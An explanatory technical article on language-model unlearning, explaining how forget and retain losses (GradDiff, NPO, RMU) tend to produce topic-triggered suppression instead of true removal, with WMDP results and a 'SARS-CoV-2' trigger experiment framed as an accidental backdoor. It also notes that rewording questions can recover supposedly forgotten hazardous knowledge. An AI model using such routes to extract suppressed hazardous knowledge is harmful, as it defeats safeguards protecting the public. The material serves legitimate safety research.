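# How retain losses push language model unlearning toward blocking by topic

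## The two losses used in unlearning

Machine unlearning means trying to remove what a trained model learned from part of its training data while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For large language models, the motives are mostly legal or protective. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists personal information that attackers can extract, copyrighted text, and knowledge that helps people do harm. Retraining a large model from scratch without the offending documents costs too much to do for every request, and outside auditors usually have no access to the original data. Most practical methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, which means continuing its training briefly on a small, chosen set of examples.

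Retraining still sets the standard. The examples that stand for the knowledge to be lost form the forget set, and the examples on which the model should behave as before form the retain set. In the ideal result the model behaves as if it had never seen the forget data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as a minimisation:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

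Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget data, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions a given method can reach, and $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions.

Nobody has $p^*$ outside the laboratory. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, fine-tuned a model on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts exist nowhere else, a model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors is a true reference. For real-world knowledge, many researchers settle for a looser aim, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call full removal: performance should get much worse on the forget set but not elsewhere. A model that produces gibberish only on the forget set meets this aim, but it doesn't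 match a retrained model, which would give a fluent wrong guess when asked about an author it had never seen.

### A weighted sum

Most fine-tuning methods minimise a sum of two terms. In a notation close to that of Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha_f \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \alpha_r \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

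The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forget set is $D_f$ and the retain set is $D_r$. In each example, $x$ is an input such as a question and $y$ is the text that goes with it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model fails, refuses or produces scrambled output on forget examples. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model's answers or internal states on retain examples are intact. The positive numbers $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set how much each term counts.

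The retain loss was a repair. The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. A language model normally learns by minimising $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text $y$ after the input $x$. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

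This quantity has no lower bound, because the logarithm of the forgotten answer's probability goes to minus infinity as that probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that forget texts also contain many ordinary words unrelated to the target knowledge. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of those words too.

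In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. The model briefly became more like the retrained model, then less like it.

Wang and colleagues measured the collateral damage with dot products between gradients, which estimate how much a training step on one loss changes another. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, their score for the forget data fell from about 0 to −350,000 within about 60 steps, and the score for all other data fell on a similar scale. A method that damages unrelated knowledge about as fast as its target isn't useful, so unlearning also needed a way to preserve the rest of what the model knew.

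### Gradient difference, NPO and RMU

Gradient difference, usually shortened to GradDiff, is the most direct repair. It keeps gradient ascent on the forget set and adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GradDiff} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Minimizing this loss makes the forget answers less likely and the retain answers more likely, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two goals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, give 1 as the typical value of $\lambda$ and warn that the forget term tends to dominate the updates anyway. The runs by Zhang and colleagues support this. On the 1% TOFU task, gradient ascent with a retain loss came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then declined drastically, just as gradient ascent alone did.

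Negative preference optimization (NPO), which the same paper introduced, changes the forget loss itself. It descends from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answer, which here is the one to be forgotten:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

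The reference probability $p_{ref}$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The added 1 inside the logarithm distinguishes NPO from gradient ascent. As the forgotten answer becomes very unlikely, the ratio goes to zero, the logarithm goes to $\log 1 = 0$, and the loss approaches its minimum.

Each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $W = 2r^\beta/(1 + r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, so the multiplier shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. At the start $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $W$ has fallen to about 0.18 by the time the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), so a twenty-token answer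 becomes that unlikely when each token's probability falls by a factor of about three. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

NPO as originally defined has no retain term, but in practice researchers add one. The effect of this term's weight surprised the researchers who proposed NPO. When they raised the weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% TOFU task, the model kept more of its general ability, as expected, but it also came to resemble the retrained model more closely on the forget set. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 reduced that resemblance. The researchers guess that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts, so the model gives fluent answers with wrong names, much as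 a retrained model would.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves output probabilities alone and works on hidden states. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. Dang and colleagues write the method as

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \alpha_f \, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha_r \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\| h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x) \big\|^2$$

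where $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $h_{ref}(x)$ is the hidden state of the frozen original at the same layer, $u$ is a random direction drawn once before training, and $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The first term drags the hidden states of forget text toward a meaningless point. The second holds the hidden states of retain text where they were. Nothing in the formula mentions an answer, right or wrong.

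*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU. One version of the paper calls the method CUT and uses a less arbitrary target than a random direction, namely the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and those for "You are an expert at" it. Later work used the random direction. Both forms train only a small part of the network, as Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at a single layer and update that layer and the two before it.

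GradDiff, NPO and RMU all date from 2024 or earlier, which is old for this field. Researchers still use them as baselines for new methods, partly because *OpenUnlearning* (2025) gathers methods, benchmarks and metrics in a shared code base. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) trains 150 unlearned models with eight methods, including these three. *TULIP* (2026) and *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) also use all three for comparison.

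In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) scored eleven methods on the 10% TOFU task. The baselines GradDiff, NPO and RMU all passed on forgetting but failed on keeping the retained knowledge. GradDiff and RMU also failed a test of whether an outsider can tell from a model's answers which data it has unlearned.

### What a retain loss compares

GradDiff and RMU differ as much in their retain terms as in their forget terms. GradDiff's retain loss trains the model on questions paired with correct answers, and falls as those answers become more likely. This can shift the model, because the loss rewards the exact wording in the retain set even where the original model would have worded the answer differently or got it wrong.

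Other retain losses train the updated model to match the original, including its mistakes. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in a retain text, it compares the two models' distributions over the next token, and it is zero when they are identical. Dang and colleagues also use the squared difference between log-probabilities. Wang and colleagues judged KL a promising choice. RMU's retain term matches hidden states, which constrains how the model represents a text as well as what it outputs.

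Whichever comparison a method uses, it computes the retain loss only on retain examples, so a model that changes its behaviour only when it detects the forget topic has almost no retain loss.

### WMDP and MMLU

Unlearning papers often use two sets of multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built with subject experts, tests knowledge close to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They removed the most sensitive questions before release. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, while Li and colleagues give a larger total of 4,157 for their version. MMLU is a broad exam in academic subjects, used to check how much knowledge the model retains. Both offer four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%.

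Successful unlearning therefore brings WMDP accuracy close to 25% and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged. Li and colleagues used CUT to lower the WMDP scores of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) combines both goals into one score by adding the distance of the biology and cybersecurity scores from chance to the change in MMLU.

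These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The usual scoring takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates highest, so it always returns an answer. A score of 25% is equally consistent with a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it but produces noise whenever the subject comes up. The MMLU average can also hide large drops in related subjects, because few of its questions are close to the forget topic. In the Zephyr experiment, the average fell by 1.5 points, while the scores for virology and computer security dropped sharply.

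### Gates, blocks and two kinds of error

An office example helps separate these possibilities. A company is secretly negotiating to buy a rival, under the code name Mercury. The receptionist knows all about it, but her manager has told her to say nothing. She listens for the word "Mercury" and tells any caller who uses it that she can't help.

Her listening corresponds to a gate, a learned mechanism in a model that detects the forget topic and changes the output only when it detects it. Her reply corresponds to a block, which in a model may be a refusal, a wrong answer or gibberish. She still knows about the deal, so this is suppression, where the knowledge stays in the model's weights but the model does not express it. A new temp who has never heard of the deal corresponds to removal, where the knowledge is no longer in the weights.

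A caller who asks about Mercury learns nothing from either the receptionist or the temp, but the receptionist makes two mistakes that the temp doesn't. She refuses to tell a caller how far Mercury is from the Sun. This is a false alarm, where a harmless question is blocked. She also answers a caller who asks, without using the code name, which rival the company is buying. This is a miss, where a question about supposedly forgotten knowledge gets a correct answer.

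Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call the two errors over-forgetting and under-forgetting. Their tests on the Challenger space shuttle disaster include close counterparts of both calls. One question asks which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". An RMU model replied with the word "Answer" over and over, which is over-forgetting. Another question asks how many seconds into the flight the January 1986 disaster occurred, without naming the shuttle, and a correct answer to it counts as under-forgetting.

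An unlearning method meant to remove knowledge may suppress it instead. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression, but they also review a growing number of findings that the methods meant for removal work much like suppression.

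## Why the two losses together reward blocking by topic

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has, in a sense, forgotten what it was supposed to forget. Zhang and colleagues mention this case to show why forgetting alone is a poor goal, since the model is useless for everything else. A retain loss rules out this solution, but a model can still easily satisfy both losses by giving the same reply only when the forget topic comes up.

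### A gated copy of the original has no retain loss

Write $f_0$ for the original model, $b$ for the block, and $g(x)$ for a gate that equals 1 when it detects the forget topic and 0 otherwise. The gated model is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_0(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \\ b & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the retain loss compares the new model with the original, as the KL divergence and RMU's hidden-state term both do. If the gate is 0 on every retain example, the two models match there and the retain loss is zero, its lowest possible value. If the gate is 1 on every forget example, the forget loss depends only on $b$, which can be whatever output minimizes it. When both conditions hold, no other model has a lower total loss. This is true regardless of how the gated model treats inputs outside the two sets or how much knowledge is left in $f_0$.

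Dang and colleagues write the goal of unlearning for hidden states in almost this form, with a fixed target as the block. They compare the result to a backdoor triggered by words from the forget set, and conclude that current methods hide knowledge without erasing it. The formula only describes a model that would satisfy the losses, and experiments are needed to show whether training produces that model.

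The argument is weaker for retain losses that use correct answers, such as GradDiff's. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) lists this kind of loss as one of the two usual choices. Under such a loss, a gated copy of the original model makes the same mistakes on the retain set as the original, so its retain loss is above zero and further training can lower it. But one can attach a gate to whichever model has the lowest retain loss, and this leaves the loss unchanged as long as the gate doesn't fire on the retain set.

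### Why a retrained model can score worse

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, which it outputs for every input. Fitting it by least squares to three examples with labels 10, 10 and 16 sets that number to their mean, 12. Retraining without the third example sets it to 10. Under a retain loss that measures squared difference from the original model's outputs, the retrained model has an error of $(10-12)^2 = 4$ on each retain example, and the original has an error of zero. A retain loss based on the labels reverses these errors, giving zero for the retrained model and 4 per example for the original.

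Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the general version for linear regression. Retraining without the forget set changes the outputs on any inputs $X_a$ by

$$X_a\theta_r^* - X_a\theta^* = \frac{1}{n}\, X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top e_f$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the weights fitted to all $n$ examples and $\theta_r^*$ are the retrained weights. The rows of $X_f$ are the forget inputs, and $e_f$ is the original model's error on them, prediction minus label. The matrix $H_r = \frac{1}{n}X_r^\top X_r + \lambda I$ measures how strongly the retain inputs $X_r$ and a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights resist changes to the weights in each direction. The one-number model has no penalty, $H_r$ is $2/3$, and $e_f$ is $12 - 16 = -4$, so the formula gives $\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{2}\cdot(-4) = -2$, the drop from 12 to 10.

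Substituting the retain inputs for $X_a$ shows what happens to the retain outputs. The result is usually not zero. It is zero when the forget and retain inputs share no features, which is rarely true of two sets of English sentences.

In language models the change may be small. In the GRU paper, Wang and colleagues report a combined score for retained authors, real authors and world facts on TOFU. For Llama-2-7B, the score was 0.63 with all the data, and 0.60 and 0.61 after fresh fine-tuning without 5% and 10% of the authors. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the corresponding scores were 0.52, 0.52 and 0.53. Two fine-tuning runs would differ a little even on the same data, so these scores give a rough size for the effect and don't isolate its cause. They are also averages, which can hide differences that cancel out, while KL divergence adds up the differences at every token.

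The retrained model can also score badly on the forget loss. A model that never saw a topic still forms ordinary hidden states when it reads about it. Those states are far from RMU's random target, so RMU's forget loss is high. NPO penalizes the retrained model less, but if retraining makes a forgotten answer a thousand times less likely, the NPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ still falls only from 13.9 to 8.1, and its minimum is zero. A forget loss that rewards refusals also penalizes fluent wrong guesses. All three losses are lowest for models that do something unusual when the topic appears, so never having learned the topic isn't enough to minimize them.

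### The forget loss moves first

Unlearning starts from the original model, so a retain loss that penalizes differences from that model starts at zero. Because zero is also the loss's minimum, its gradient is zero, and the first update comes entirely from the forget loss.

That first push can be large. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, studied forget losses that train a model to answer "No idea". Let $q$ be the probability that the model already gives to the next token of this refusal. With a KL forget loss, the size of the gradient is $2(1-q)$, measured on the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities. At the start $q$ is close to zero, because the model was about to answer the question, so the gradient is close to its maximum. Their own method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, for which the size is

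$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At $q = 0.001$, the KL gradient has size 1.998 and the Jensen–Shannon gradient 0.007. In the runs with KL, the quality of the model's general answers dropped sharply early on and never recovered. With Jensen–Shannon, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size and quality held steady. So we can't rely on the retain loss to reverse early damage, even on the kind of text it covers.

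What it does push back against follows from a short calculation. Let $d$ be the change in the weights since the start. For small changes, a retain loss that copies the original is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top A\, d$$

where $A$ is a matrix that depends only on the retain examples. The gradient is $Ad$. If a change in the weights leaves the outputs on the retain examples as they were, $Ad$ is zero and nothing pulls that change back. The part of $d$ that spills over onto retain examples shrinks, and the part that affects only the forget topic stays. So does any part that affects harmless questions whose features don't appear in the retain set.

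*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes this last kind of damage. The model loses more and more knowledge it should keep as fine-tuning proceeds, especially knowledge the retain set doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues raise a similar worry about TOFU, where the retain set covers only other fictitious authors, though the goal is to preserve knowledge of everything from the sciences to the humanities.

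The order is different for retain losses based on correct answers. Singh and colleagues used that kind of loss for their GradDiff and NPO baselines, so the retain term in those runs doesn't start at zero. In the one-number model, GradDiff starts the output at 12, and both terms initially push it down. The retain term lowers the error on the two 10s by moving the output toward them, and the forget term raises the error on the 16 by moving the output away from it. Below 10, the retain term pushes the output up while the forget term still pushes it down.

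Wang and colleagues observed a conflict of this sort in a language model. They ran gradient ascent and NPO on the 5% TOFU task and tracked the angle between the forget and retain gradients. The alignment dropped sharply during training while the retain loss rose. To a first approximation, a forget step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by

$$-\eta\,\langle g_f, g_r\rangle$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the two gradients. The retain loss rises when they point in opposing directions and barely changes when they are at right angles. Their method, GRU, removes the opposing component from each forget step. What's left is a step that lowers the forget loss while leaving the retain loss alone, at least to first order. A gate is one way to use such steps.

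### A linear layer learns a classifier

We still have to explain why the surviving change should look like a detector. The reason is easiest to see in a single linear layer, where the derivation needs only ordinary least squares.

A linear layer multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$. Unlearning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, which changes the layer's output by $\Delta W h$. Suppose this change should equal some fixed vector $v$ for every forget state, for instance a displacement large enough to scramble the layers above, and should be zero for every retain state. Least squares then minimises

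$$\sum_{h \in F} \|\Delta W h - v\|^2 + \sum_{h \in R} \|\Delta W h\|^2$$

where $F$ is the set of forget states and $R$ is the set of retain states.

Take one coordinate of the output, say the third. Its target is $v_3$ on forget states and 0 on retain states. Apart from the factor $v_3$, this is the problem of predicting 1 for forget states and 0 for retain states. The fourth coordinate poses the same problem with the factor $v_4$, and so on for all the others. One set of weights solves them all:

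$$\Delta W = v\,w^\top, \qquad w = \arg\min_w \sum_{h \in F}(w \cdot h - 1)^2 + \sum_{h \in R}(w \cdot h)^2$$

If several choices of $w$ fit equally well, take the smallest, which is also what gradient descent from zero reaches.

The edited layer adds $(w \cdot h)\,v$ to its old output. The score $w \cdot h$ measures how much a state $h$ resembles the forget set, and $w$ is a linear classifier with labels 1 for forget and 0 for retain. The classifier $w$ acts as the gate, and $v$ acts as the block. The objective has no explicit classifier term, but it rewards changing the output on forget states while leaving it unchanged on retain states, and a linear layer can do that only through such a classifier.

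Statisticians know this classifier well. When the states include a constant feature, a textbook result says that the remaining weights point along Fisher's linear discriminant,

$$w \propto S^{-1}(m_f - m_r)$$

where $m_f$ and $m_r$ are the average forget and retain states and $S$ measures the spread within each group. The formula gives a large weight to features that differ between the groups and vary little inside them.

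Zhao and colleagues' solution for GradDiff on linear models contains a similar product. Its weights differ from the retrained weights by $H_r^{-1}X_f^\top$ times a vector that depends on the errors on the forget set. The forget inputs replace the difference in averages and $H_r$ replaces the spread, so features that are rare among the retain examples count for more. The comparison with a classifier is an inference from their formula, not one of their results.

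A change in the weights that has the form of a classifier does not, on its own, prove suppression, because the factor $H_r^{-1}X_f^\top$ also appears in their formula for retraining. With one forget example, retraining and GradDiff move a linear model along the same line, but GradDiff moves it further. In the one-number model, retraining moves the output from 12 to 10, while GradDiff with a weight of 0.5 on the forget term moves it to 8.

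### The Mercury calls as numbers

We can reduce the receptionist example from the previous section to a problem small enough to solve by hand. Each caller's question has two features. The topic feature is 1 for a question about the secret takeover and 0 otherwise. The shared feature is 1 for every question and represents what all questions to the office have in common. A question about the takeover is then $(1,1)$, and a question about opening hours is $(0,1)$.

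If training uses only the takeover question, with no retain set, the smallest $w$ that gives that question a score of 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The question about opening hours then scores 0.5, so it receives half the block. The weight is split equally between the topic and being a question because nothing in training distinguished the two.

Adding the question about opening hours to the retain set changes the solution to $w = (1,0)$, so that question scores 0. We can follow gradient descent toward this solution from $w = (0,0)$, using half the squared error for each example and a step size of 0.5. The retain error is zero at first, so the first step comes only from the forget example and gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The forget example now scores 1 and contributes no gradient, but the retain question scores 0.5. The next step therefore lowers the shared weight and gives $(0.5, 0.25)$. The topic weight doesn't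 change because the question about opening hours has no topic feature. The forget score is now 0.75, so the forget loss has a nonzero gradient again, and over many steps $w$ approaches $(1,0)$.

A retain example closer to the secret deal is harder to accommodate. Let a question about another company's already public takeover be $(0.8, 1)$. Under $w = (1,0)$ it scores 0.8, almost as high as the secret deal's score. With it in the retain set, there are three examples to fit and only two weights, and the best compromise is about $(0.71, -0.10)$. The public takeover drops to 0.48, but the secret one also drops, to 0.62. A threshold between the two scores would still separate them, but the gap is only about 0.14.

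Suppose next that the forget question contains the code name. A third feature, keyword, is 1 when the word "Mercury" appears, so the forget question becomes $(1,1,1)$, the question about opening hours becomes $(0,1,0)$ and the one about the public takeover becomes $(0.8,1,0)$. With the last two in the retain set, $w = (0,0,1)$ fits all the training examples exactly. This gate responds only to the code name. It misses a question about the deal that doesn't use the code name, which scores 0. It also gives a false alarm when a caller asks how far Mercury is from the Sun, $(0,1,1)$, which scores 1.

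The table gives the least-squares scores for four retain sets. In each row, the forget set is the single question about the deal that uses the code name.

| Retain set | $w$ | Deal, with code name | Deal, without code name | Planet Mercury | Public takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Opening hours, public takeover | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
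| Opening hours, planet Mercury | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All three | (0.61, −0.24, 0.44) | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Adding the public takeover to the first retain set moves all the weight onto the code name. So a retain example close to the topic can make the gate cruder if the gate can rely on a keyword instead. Adding the planet moves the weight onto the topic, but it also nearly blocks the public takeover. With all three, the harmless questions score low, but so does the deal when the caller leaves out the code name. Peleg and colleagues state the general point as "The retain set thus defines the effective forget set", and they found keyword triggering in a real model when "Challenger" appeared only in the forget examples.

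### Where the argument could fail

The most serious gap is that real removal can also satisfy both losses. Deleting the forgotten knowledge from the copy of $f_0$ inside the gated model from the start of this section leaves both losses unchanged, as long as the retain outputs stay the same. The losses therefore reward the block whether or not the knowledge is still in the model.

Fine-tuning probably favors suppression over removal because it starts at the original model and takes a limited number of steps, which gives an advantage to solutions that need only small changes. A gate needs only a readout and a displacement, whereas removal requires finding and altering every place where the knowledge is stored. Once the block works, neither loss pushes the model further toward removal. The argument is stronger for RMU, which updates only three layers and leaves whatever the other layers store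 in place. For methods that update every weight, the argument is only plausible, and measurements inside the models are needed to settle it.

Models with nearly equal losses can still behave differently. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then made them forget one digit. Four unlearning methods produced nearly the same forget loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and zero accuracy on the forgotten digit. But the typical distance between their raw outputs on that digit and those of a retrained model ranged from 0.009 to 0.509.

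Language models aren't linear, either. In the example, a score of 0.48 produces about half the block. In a deep network, the later layers may turn that score into a complete block or into no visible effect. Training may also change the layers below the gate, which can change the features themselves. Zhao and colleagues extended their formulas to nonlinear networks by treating the networks as approximately linear near the retrained model. In two small image tasks, the predicted changes in output correlated with the actual ones at 0.89 to 0.98 on forget examples and 0.72 to 0.97 on retain examples. But these solutions lay very close to the retrained model. Practical unlearning always starts from the original model, and the researchers warn that training from there can arrive at a different solution where the predictions fail.

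Their test on a language model gave weaker results. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, they used the same geometry to rank retain examples by how much unlearning would disturb them, before running any unlearning. The rank correlations with the actual disturbance were 0.26 to 0.49, well above chance but no better than those from simpler measures such as each example's loss. So overlap with the forget set helps predict which retain examples unlearning disturbs, but a linear account misses much of the rest. The scores in the Mercury table are better treated as a ranking than as exact values.

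No gate can separate a forget state from an identical retain state, because any function of the state gives both the same score. With one of each, least squares settles on 0.5. The one-number model is an extreme case, since it has no features to tell its examples apart, and GradDiff moved its output on all of them. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly notes that in any direction of the weights where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, an update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

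A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states for "In what year did" are the same whether the question goes on to a space shuttle or a football club. A gate can't separate the two questions until the words that distinguish them appear. Where forget and retain texts overlap this much, the theory predicts weak forgetting or damage to retained knowledge rather than a clean block.

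### What the theory predicts

If unlearning mostly builds gates, the model should fail more often on harmless questions that contain features common in the forget set and absent from the retain set. Adding a single word with those features should sometimes be enough to cause a failure, even when the rest of the question is unrelated to the topic. A model that had simply lost the knowledge could still answer these questions. A gated model should also answer questions about forgotten knowledge correctly more often when their wording avoids whatever the gate detects.

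If the model blocks by topic, a probe on its hidden states should be able to tell forget inputs from retain inputs. That alone is weak evidence, because a model that hasn't gone through unlearning also represents what a text is about. A better test is whether unlearning shifts the hidden states of different forget inputs in a common direction while leaving those of retain inputs unchanged. Undoing that shift should bring correct answers back without any new training on the facts. If they don't return, then unlearning more likely removed the facts, or the block has a second part that the experiment missed.

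An untouched model with a topic classifier and a block attached should be able to match unlearning methods on the standard scores, because those scores reward the same two things as the losses. Changing only the retain examples, while keeping the method and the forget set fixed, should change which questions are blocked. Adding harmless questions that use the forget topic's vocabulary should reduce how often other questions of that kind are wrongly blocked. Adding close neighbours of the topic should protect those neighbours, but it may also let reworded questions recover more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

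## Harmless questions that contain words from the forget topic

Most unlearning benchmarks put questions about the forget topic in one set and questions about everything else in another. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that this split rewards methods that act as classifiers. They changed TOFU by joining two questions into one prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. Many methods that looked successful on existing benchmarks did poorly on these combined questions.

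In the office example, a caller asks for the opening hours and news of Mercury in the same question. The temp gives the opening hours and says she knows nothing about Mercury. The receptionist hears the code name and says she can't help, so the caller doesn't get the opening hours either.

Dang and colleagues report that the same group also found RMU models to be fragile on general-knowledge questions containing a term from the forget set. This kind of test adds only a cue to an otherwise unchanged harmless question, so it directly checks the prediction that a single word can cause a failure. Dang and colleagues extended it to nine unlearned versions of the Zephyr model.

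### "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong answer

Researchers replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. For example, one anatomy question asks what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve near the base of the skull. The correct option, paralysis of the facial muscles, stays in place, and "SARS-CoV-2" replaces one of the others. This should make the question slightly easier because it removes a plausible wrong answer, and the original model's accuracy did rise, from 58.4% to 59.8%.

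All nine unlearned versions got worse. Three used methods that work on hidden states, namely RMU and two variants, Adaptive RMU and RSV, which choose the random target differently. The other six used methods that work on output probabilities. These pair NPO, a simplified NPO (SimNPO) or direct preference optimization (DPO) with one of two retain losses, KL divergence or the mean squared error (MSE) between log-probabilities. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer. The last column of the table shows results for a remedy explained below.

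| Model | Ordinary MMLU (%) | With "SARS-CoV-2" (%) | With "SARS-CoV-2", trained with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
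| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

The paper reports that methods that work on hidden states reduce accuracy by an average of 23.3% relative to the original model, and methods that work on output probabilities reduce it by 43.3%. In percentage points, the averages from the table are 13.3 and 26.0. For RMU alone, the paper reports a reduction of 19.0%, but the scores in the table give 20.9%, or 12.5 points.

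The worst case is the model trained with DPO and the MSE retain loss. It answered more than half of the ordinary questions correctly, but did no better than guessing when the options included the virus name, a failure that its ordinary MMLU score doesn't show.

Dang and colleagues used a separate language model to rank two-word phrases from the forget documents by how close each phrase's meaning was to that of its whole document. The closest phrases lowered accuracy on harmless questions the most. This fits a gate whose score rises with resemblance to the forget topic, and it's harder to explain if all out-of-place phrases confuse the model equally.

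RMU's accuracy also fell as the phrases got longer, from 52.7% with two words to 48.3% with four, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. The tables for these tests don't include the original model, so part of the decline could come from the distraction of a long, irrelevant option. NPO with KL doesn't show the same pattern, since it was already at chance with two words.

### Forget words as backdoor triggers

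In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data so that a trigger, such as an odd phrase, produces an output the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning creates a backdoor by accident. The forget set corresponds to the poisoned data, its words act as the triggers, and RMU's random target takes the place of the attacker's chosen output. The retain set supplies the clean examples. When a harmless question contains a trigger, the model's hidden states move toward the random target, and the model gives a wrong answer or nonsense.

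This is the gate and the block under other names, with more emphasis on individual words. The mathematics in the paper describes something looser, though. It assumes that a forget word adds random noise to the hidden state $z$ of a harmless question:

$$z^{per} = z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the noise. If the noise is small, the output changes by roughly $J^\top \epsilon$, where $J$ measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the hidden state, so more noise makes the answers vary more. The researchers therefore predicted that RMU would become more fragile as $c$, the distance to its random target, increased. Accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as $c$ rose.

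The backdoor account makes the same prediction about $c$, but it differs on direction. A trigger should push hidden states toward one fixed target, while the assumed noise is equally likely to push them in any direction. The evidence for the noise assumption is a plot of the changes in hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, where the points form a roughly bell-shaped cloud centred near zero. But principal component analysis, the standard way of finding those directions, first subtracts the average change, which would hide any push that all the questions share. So the plot is weak evidence against a fixed direction. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the noise assumption.

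### Training with noise on the retain examples

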